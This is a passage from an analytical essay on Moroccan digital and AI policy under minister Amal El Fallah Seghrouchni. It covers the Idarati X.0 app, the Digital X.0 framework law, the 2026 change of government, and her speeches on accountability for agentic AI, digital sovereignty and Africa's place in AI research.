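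### Public services on paper and online

The US International Trade Administration counted more than 300 public services available online to Moroccans by early 2025, and more than 200 to companies. Most of these must date from before her term. Press reports of her June 2026 answer and of the handover include no later total, so there is no good measure of how many services went online while she was minister. The agency also estimates that 1,800 villages had no internet access, which limits the use of online services there.

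Her main idea for public services was a "tell us once" rule. A citizen would give a document to one office, and other offices would get it from there instead of asking the citizen again. In December 2025 she still spoke of the rule in the future tense.

The rule was to be applied through Idarati X.0, an app giving access to many public services. CNDP and the ministry announced the first partners in February 2026. They included the land registry, the road safety agency, the social security fund and three companies, according to CNDP's *IDARATI Meta-Application, powered by a national wallet, at the service of citizens* (2026). The app would rely on a digital wallet that stores official documents securely on a person's phone. The wallet would be linked to the national identity card, which the police directorate issues. A driver might keep a licence and a proof of address in the wallet and send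 both to an office without visiting it.

At that point the partners were still choosing the architecture. We Are Tech Africa's *Morocco Strengthens E-Government Architecture With Idarati X.0* describes four phases over about six months, from a comparison with existing systems to an estimate of building and running costs. Even on schedule, the partners would have had only a design and a cost estimate by late summer 2026, not a working app. In November, Rahhou's list of future projects included a platform to serve citizens and the administration.

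El Fallah Seghrouchni's reform of the administration is harder to assess. Two laws already governed it when she arrived, one setting out a charter for public services and the other simplifying procedures. MCG24's *Morocco* reported that she announced a tool for public bodies to regularly measure their own digital maturity. She also had a national plan for administrative transformation drawn up, to simplify procedures, improve transparency, develop staff and move decisions out of the capital. Rahhou's figures from November suggest some progress on the groundwork. Officials had organised and linked about 2,800 administrative procedures, and had examined nearly 10,000 legal texts for requirements missing from that list, which the government must identify before it can simplify them. But no published figures show that a typical procedure became shorter or needed fewer documents.

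### Digital X.0 and the other bills

Most of these projects needed a clearer legal basis, which Digital X.0 was supposed to provide. It was to be a framework law, which sets general aims and principles and leaves much of the detail to later laws and decrees. El Fallah Seghrouchni presented it in October 2025, six months after hackers stole data from the social security fund. In early November the draft was with the General Secretariat of the Government, which checks legal texts before they go to Parliament.

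Njoya described three priorities:

1. data governance, with rules for the protection and circulation of data that fit the existing privacy law
2. digital identity, with a separate identity for each sector so that an office could see only the data it needed
3. interoperability, the ability of different computer systems to exchange information, on the basis of consent that can be traced

A mother applying to the social security fund for an allowance might need her child's birth certificate. Under "tell us once", the fund would obtain it from the register office. Digital X.0 would require her to authorise the exchange first, and the system would record her consent. She would have different identities in social security and health care, so a clerk handling the allowance could not use the first to open her hospital file. The design is meant to make sharing easier without giving every office access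 to everything. A weakness is that consent may mean little if refusing it means losing the allowance or making another trip across town.

The draft also included principles of ethics and accountability for algorithms in public offices and private companies, according to CADE's *Morocco introduces Digital X.0 law to drive AI governance and digital sovereignty*. These principles would have given some of the ideas in the UNESCO Recommendation legal force in Morocco. El Fallah Seghrouchni later put more emphasis on security. According to Yabiladi's *Facing cyber threats, Morocco moves to reinforce legislation*, she said in a radio interview that the law was a cornerstone of Morocco's cybersecurity strategy and that her ministry had written it with the police directorate, the DGSSI, the CNDP and the Digital Development Agency.

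El Fallah Seghrouchni also announced a law on digital services at a conference in Marrakech in November 2025, according to Morocco World News' *Morocco Advances Digital Sovereignty with Ethical Framework for Platforms and AI*. In her June 2026 answer to Parliament, she described a bill on digital administration, with provisions on the use of AI and safeguards for personal data and information security. This bill may have been a narrower version of Digital X.0 or a separate text; the press account of her answer does not mention Digital X.0.

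Four days after that account appeared, Hanae Belkheir explained her own proposal for a national AI agency in an interview with Chaker (2026), *Proposition de loi pour créer une Agence nationale de l’IA*. It was a member's bill rather than a government bill. The idea had come up before, in an AI bill that Morocco World News (2024) covered in April 2024 and that listed cyberattacks, deepfake videos and misinformation as risks. In June 2026 Morocco had neither an agency nor a ministerial directorate, and the two could easily have overlapped.

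In July 2026, at the launch of a cybersecurity survey in Rabat, El Fallah Seghrouchni said that Digital X.0 was struggling to get through because it bothered many people, and that she was fighting for it, according to Le360's *Souveraineté numérique*, which summarised a newspaper report. She did not say who these people were or what they disliked.

The draft's contents suggest possible sources of resistance, though none is confirmed. Offices that exchange files informally would have to obtain and record consent, and companies would be accountable for their algorithms. Resistance could also have come from inside the state, even though four public bodies had helped write the text, because agreeing to principles is easier than giving up control of a database. American officials complained that Morocco's cloud and cybersecurity rules were too inflexible for international companies, but they were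 referring to rules already in force.

### The handover

Morocco then held parliamentary elections on 23 September 2026, and on 16 October King Mohammed VI appointed a new government under Fatima Ezzahra El Mansouri, the first woman to serve as Head of Government. AI appeared in a ministry's title for the first time, a change that Le360's *Une équipe élargie, politique, rajeunie et renouvelée* counts among the most important in the new government. Rahhou became Minister of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Transformation and Administrative Reform, with a minister delegate, Aicha Kallaa, for administrative reform. El Fallah Seghrouchni had handled both the digital and administrative reform portfolios as a minister delegate.

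At the ceremony on 19 October she listed her ministry's achievements: Digital Morocco 2030, the national AI conference, the AI roadmap and the plan for administrative transformation. Hespress' *رحو يتولى قيادة وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) gives this list, which may be incomplete and does not include Digital X.0. She could fairly claim two years of work on Digital Morocco 2030, but not its launch. The other three are an event and two plans, whose value depends largely on what her successors do with them.

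Rahhou kept much of her programme. On 10 November he presented a roadmap for AI up to 2030, with ten programmes covering data centres, the sovereign cloud, skills and public services. He also told the committee that work had begun on a framework for the use of AI. He argued that banning AI tools would be the most dangerous choice because people would keep using them without guidance.

A week later he outlined a possible law, which would prohibit some uses of AI, require a licence, declaration or monitoring for others, and leave the rest free. Using a person's voice or image without consent would be an offence, and Morocco would probably not adopt social scoring. Hespress' *المغرب يخطط لتقنين الذكاء الاصطناعي دون التزامات على الشركات العالمية* (2026) reported that the law would place no obligations on the global companies that supply AI, since in his view they only provide a service. If someone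 made a fake video of a neighbour, the law would punish that person, but the company whose tool produced the video would have no duty to prevent others like it. Rahhou said that companies could train their systems to refuse unauthorised access to data, but the law would not require them to.

He compared this approach to the European Union's. The comparison is only partly right, because the EU's AI Act regulates uses according to their risk but also imposes duties on the companies that develop AI models. Morocco has much less power to impose such duties, since a large provider could more easily leave its smaller market than the EU's. A year after Digital X.0 had reached the General Secretariat, Rahhou said the law was still a matter for reflection and discussion.

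## The public arguments: accountability, sovereignty and a voice for Africa

As minister, El Fallah Seghrouchni spoke about AI at international meetings from Riyadh to New York. She sometimes presented the Moroccan government's position and at other times drew on her years in research, most clearly in her arguments about risk and oversight.

### Explaining a machine's decision

On 16 December 2024, eight weeks after taking office, she joined a panel in Riyadh at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting. She said that transparency concerns how a system works and whether it does what people expect, while explainability is more technical and means justifying a particular decision. Her example, in Digital Watch's *High-Level Session 3* (2024), was software that scores people in medicine or the courts. She argued that these scores need reasons because a judge has to explain a judgment.

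A system can be transparent without being explainable in this sense. A hospital might publish how it built a program that ranks patients for surgery, and the patient ranked fortieth could still have no idea why she was placed there.

She said that large language models have millions or billions of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and that no human can control what happens among them. She thought people lose track of more than about three correlations. Part of her answer was to use less but better data, since a system for farmers doesn't need mining data and one for judges doesn't need health records. Clean, specialised data would make a system's inputs easier to check, but a model trained on it could still be too complex to explain.

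She also argued that regulation moves too slowly for AI. She told the panel that ChatGPT had stopped five years of work on the European Union's AI Act and that a new version might come in 2025, but the Act had been in force since August 2024. Legislators did have to add rules for general-purpose models halfway through the process, which supports her more limited point that a law can be out of date before it is finished.

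Her speech at the forum's opening was closer to a government statement. She called for a unified approach to AI ethics and regulation, and presented Morocco as one of the first countries to announce that it was implementing the UNESCO Recommendation. She also mentioned that, as a scientist, she had signed the Manhattan Declaration a month before her appointment. The declaration is a statement by AI researchers on building a shared scientific understanding of AI (IGF, *High Level Session 3 Exploring Transparency and Explainability in AI*, 2024).

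### The Geneva speech

El Fallah Seghrouchni made her fullest argument about accountability on 7 July 2026 in Geneva, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where she spoke twice on a panel about human rights and justice. Braim (2026), in *Morocco joins UN-led Geneva AI Governance Week*, describes the Dialogue as a two-day UN meeting on subjects from AI safety to human rights.

She began with harm inside the mind. Most regulation, she said, deals with things outside people, such as the climate, but nobody can measure or even perceive the effects of an algorithm that manipulates a child's psychology. So she asked how we could "audit our neurons", and she praised Chile for introducing the idea of cognitive rights in the early 2020s. Her claim about measurement is too strong, because researchers can compare large groups of children who use a product with similar groups who don't. But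 it holds for a single family trying to prove in court that an app changed their child.

She then said that regulators need to open the "black boxes" of AI. She said that very few lawyers or sociologists can understand what happens inside them, and that even AI researchers sometimes lack the tools (Johnson, 2026, *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?*).

Asked to choose one topic for a 30-second final round, El Fallah Seghrouchni picked agentic AI and called accountability for it probably the most significant legal challenge of the decade. In a network of autonomous agents, she said, the final decision does not originate with a human. If A, B and C each do a little of the work, the result can be bad without anyone being able to say which of them went wrong, when, or how to divide the blame.

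To show the scale of the problem, she cited 52 million administrative transactions in Morocco. The United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, gives this as a daily figure for the Idarati X.0 app, while Manlaykhaaf (2026), in *Morocco Advances AI and Digital Partnerships in Geneva*, gives nearly 52 million a year for the country, or about 142,000 a day. The annual figure must be right, since Morocco has fewer than 40 million people and the app was still at the design stage in February. She did not say that AI agents were handling these transactions, so the figure shows how much work agents might one day take on.

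Her remedy was what she called unfolding: drawing a causal graph of the whole network, with a node for each step, and identifying which rights apply at each node and where protection is missing. The word probably comes from her early research. In the theory of Petri nets, the notation she and Haddad extended in the 1990s, an unfolding lays out every event that could occur in a system and shows which events depend on which. She added three obligations:

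1. structured documentation of which agent does what, and when, for any chain of agents in a public service
2. an identifiable human being in charge of all issues that affect people's rights
3. a right to redress that works fast enough to match the speed of the AI

### One refused allowance

Suppose a mother who earns 3,000 dirhams a month applies for an allowance open to people earning less than 4,000. One agent reads her payslip, which covers two months, and records the total of 6,000 as her monthly income. A second agent checks this figure against an employment register, which still lists a job she has left that also paid 6,000. The figures match, so the agent marks her income as verified. A third agent applies the 4,000 limit and refuses the claim.

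If the payslip agent had read the document correctly, or if the register had been up to date, the two figures would have differed and an official would have looked at the file. The refusal resulted from both errors together, and the agent that issued it applied the rule correctly. El Fallah Seghrouchni described this situation with A, B and C.

Her graph would show the wrong figure entering at the payslip and passing the check against the register. It would also show a gap in the mother's protection, because she can appeal against the refusal but had no chance to correct the "verified" mark, which nobody told her about. This has to be documented at the time, because a language model might read the same payslip correctly on a second attempt. The graph could not show why the model misread the payslip.

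The main objection is that the mother can win without any of this. The social security fund refused her, so the fund is responsible, whatever software it used. Article 79 of Morocco's Code of Obligations and Contracts, which dates from 1913, already makes the state liable for damage that its administration directly causes. A supreme court judge from the Dominican Republic took this view on the Geneva panel, saying that no public institution can justify a decision by pointing to the system's output. A specialist interviewed by AI Magazine (2026) calls the principle "non-delegable responsibility", meaning that an organisation that deploys an agent cannot transfer accountability for it.

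Others see more of a gap in the law. Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* argues that liability rules do not specifically address harm from AI, and Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, say that the law is unprepared for the agentic systems now coming into use. Europe's newest rules are in an EU directive that member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people, even if the company was not at fault, but not for lost money. It would therefore not help in a case like the mother's, where the loss is a refused allowance.

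The objection is right about who owes the mother her allowance. When El Fallah Seghrouchni says we don't know which agent is accountable, she confuses which program caused the error with who is legally responsible for it. But if one mother wins in court, the other people whose two-month payslips the agent misread will still not have been identified, and her judgment may come a year after she needed the money. The fund must also still work out whether it can recover the cost from a supplier. Documentation and fast redress would help with all of these problems. Her proposals therefore work better as additions to existing liability than as the "new accountability paradigm" El Fallah Seghrouchni called for.

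Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the same session that human oversight requires an identified person with the authority, competence, time and independence to change a decision or stop the system. Of these, time could cost the most. If one in a hundred of Morocco's 52 million transactions needed review, and an official could review 20 each working day, the state would need about 120 full-time officials. That is affordable, but naming one responsible person on a web page would not be enough.

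She said little about catastrophic risk in these speeches. In Riyadh she described the fear that AI will dominate the world or become more intelligent than people as a barrier to adoption, alongside the shortage of skilled staff, but did not discuss whether the fear might be justified. When she spoke of humans being unable to control a model, she meant that they cannot follow or predict its workings. When she demanded at the end of her Geneva speech that an algorithm never be autonomous with regard to rights and the law, she was referring to decisions affecting individuals. She gave no view in these speeches on AI systems that resist correction or help someone build a weapon.

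### Sovereignty and language

Her argument for digital sovereignty, a state's control over the data, computing and software it depends on, became more specific over time. She favoured a "hybrid approach" at a summit at the World Bank in Washington in March 2025. Under this approach, states would keep control of critical infrastructure and sensitive data while taking part in an open, collaborative AI ecosystem, according to the Embassy of Morocco's *Morocco Advocates for a Balanced Approach to AI Development* (2025).

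After the national AI conference of July 2025, she put the case more strongly at the Rabat launch of Live Intelligence, a generative AI product from Orange Morocco, as APA News reported. She said digital transformation was impossible without national control over technology and data. She called a sovereign cloud a strategic priority and asked for an ethical and transparent framework for AI, developed with the data protection commission. Orange Morocco developed the product with Orange Business, and both belong to the same French group.

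By June 2026 she was presenting open-source AI as a way to reconcile control with cooperation. Moho Amer (2026) reported in *Morocco Outlines Digital Sovereignty Vision at UN Open Source Week* that Morocco co-organised the event in New York that month. El Fallah Seghrouchni told a meeting there that sovereignty requires openness, because states can audit an open model, adapt it to their languages and laws, and contribute to it. She added that an open model is of little use without trusted data, computing power and skilled people. The projects she cited included a "data factory" to turn public records into material AI can use, and a shared store of software for public offices.

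Language is the most practical part of this argument. A person who wants a birth certificate might begin a request in Darija with *bghit*, "I want", where standard Arabic has *urid*. Darija also borrows from French, Spanish and Amazigh, and has no single accepted spelling. In Riyadh she warned that a model that works in Arabic will not work as well in a dialect, and that some languages lack the basic building blocks for computing. She also argued that people who don't speak a region's language cannot understand its culture.

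At the New York meeting, an official from Japan's digital agency described what adapting a model can involve. The agency asked leading lawyers to write 140 multiple-choice questions to test whether AI models understood Japanese law. On seven of them, three different models gave the same answer, which contradicted the official one. The lawyers rechecked and found errors or ambiguities in four of their questions. The official concluded that a country's own test data may matter more than its computing power. Morocco would need a similar test, written by people who know its law and speak Darija and Amazigh, before it could trust even a model it had built itself.

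The objection to El Fallah Seghrouchni's case is that Morocco relied on foreign suppliers for much of what she called sovereign. At the Orange launch she described the national roadmap's main focus as developing local skills through a partnership with France's Mistral AI. The "hybrid approach" is a partial answer, since no country of Morocco's size makes everything itself. A foreign company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but an open model on a server in Rabat would keep working if the supplier left, although replacement chips would still come from abroad. Open models therefore give Morocco some protection against losing a supplier, but only if it has engineers to maintain them. New York State's chief AI officer made this point at the same meeting, warning that users of open models get no support from a vendor.

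The ambition remained in October 2026, just before the change of government. Senhaji (2026), in *IA : le Maroc veut être aussi du côté des concepteurs*, described "AI Made in Morocco" as a wish to design the technology as well as use it.

### A voice for Africa

She made the same claim for Africa. Moho Amer (2026), in *Web Summit Qatar*, reports that on 3 February 2026 she called for language models that other African and Arab countries could copy and run locally. She was speaking at Web Summit Qatar, a technology conference in Doha. Later that month, at the AI summit in New Delhi, she warned of a "two-speed AI" and told a round table chaired by the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, that AI must not become "an invisible frontier" between those who have computing power, data and talent and those who do not.

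Le7tv's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni Highlights in New Delhi Morocco’s Vision* also reports figures from the speech, including 22,649 students in more than 500 digital degree programmes and a target of 22,500 graduates a year by 2027, up from 8,000. These figures are hard to reconcile. If a typical degree takes three years, 22,649 students would yield about 7,500 graduates a year, roughly the present level. To meet the target, Morocco would need about three times as many students, unless the target also counts courses outside the enrolment figure. The Job in Tech retraining programme was to reach 14,000 people over three years and had 2,664 in training.

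On 23 March 2026 she gave a lecture at Princeton University on Africa's development in the age of AI. *Morocco Showcases AI Vision at Princeton’s Africa Impact Lectures* (Afeznaoui, 2026) reports that she singled out distributed and multi-agent systems as a driver of sustainable development and better public services. This emphasis was clearly her own, since other ministers rarely promote a particular branch of computer science. The report gives no example of such a system solving a problem in Africa.

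Her most concrete proposal for Africa came at the New York meeting in June, when a UNDP official asked for one starting point that could make the most difference. El Fallah Seghrouchni chose research. She put Africa's share of the world's research publications at under 1 per cent, probably meaning publications on AI, and said that countries could not solve hard problems by copying and pasting existing software. She wanted a body like the European Commission to fund joint projects across Africa and the Arab world. In her years working on Horizon, the EU's research programme, she had seen people from many countries tackle European problems together. She pointed out that the water shortage in southern Morocco is not the same problem as in France or Germany. The United Nations' *D4SD Hub* (2026) records that she invited those present to join an advisory board.

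The idea was specific and drew on long experience, but she named no budget, members or date. The current Horizon programme has about 95 billion euros over seven years. The Digital for Sustainable Development hub, which was to host the advisory board, has roughly a thousandth as much per year. A senior UNDP official at the meeting said that only 5 per cent of AI innovators in Africa have the computing power they need, and that governments' political ambition far exceeds their capacity to carry it out.

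Much of the rest of El Fallah Seghrouchni's public argument was common in Moroccan diplomacy. MAP, the state news agency, quoted her as saying at a G20 event on digital investment in Africa that Morocco was ready to share its experience. Morocco's UN ambassador, Omar Hilale, called access to AI a requirement for justice, according to Assahifa's *Morocco Positions Itself as Global Bridge-Builder in AI Governance, Says Omar Hilale*. The foreign minister, Nasser Bourita, concentrated on security and warned that irresponsible use could fuel cyberattacks, false information and international tension, according to Moho Amer's *Nasser Bourita Calls for the Responsible Use of AI* (2025). El Fallah Seghrouchni's warning about a two-speed AI belongs with these official appeals, and in New Delhi she presented Morocco's policy as following the King's guidelines. The causal graph and the research fund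 seem much more like her own ideas.

### Women in AI

The Geneva panel also discussed who builds AI. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, said that women make up 30 per cent of the AI workforce worldwide and that 88 per cent of leading AI researchers are men. Of 138 countries assessed, 24 mentioned gender in their national AI strategies, and 18 had substantive measures.

El Fallah Seghrouchni, one of the relatively few women to have led an AI research team, devoted her time on the panel to cognitive manipulation and agentic AI. Tarjwomen, the reading tool from her years at AI Movement, was meant to help women as users of AI. Training programmes could bring more women into the profession, but Le7tv's report of her New Delhi figures gives no breakdown by sex for the 22,649 students or the 2,664 people in Job in Tech.
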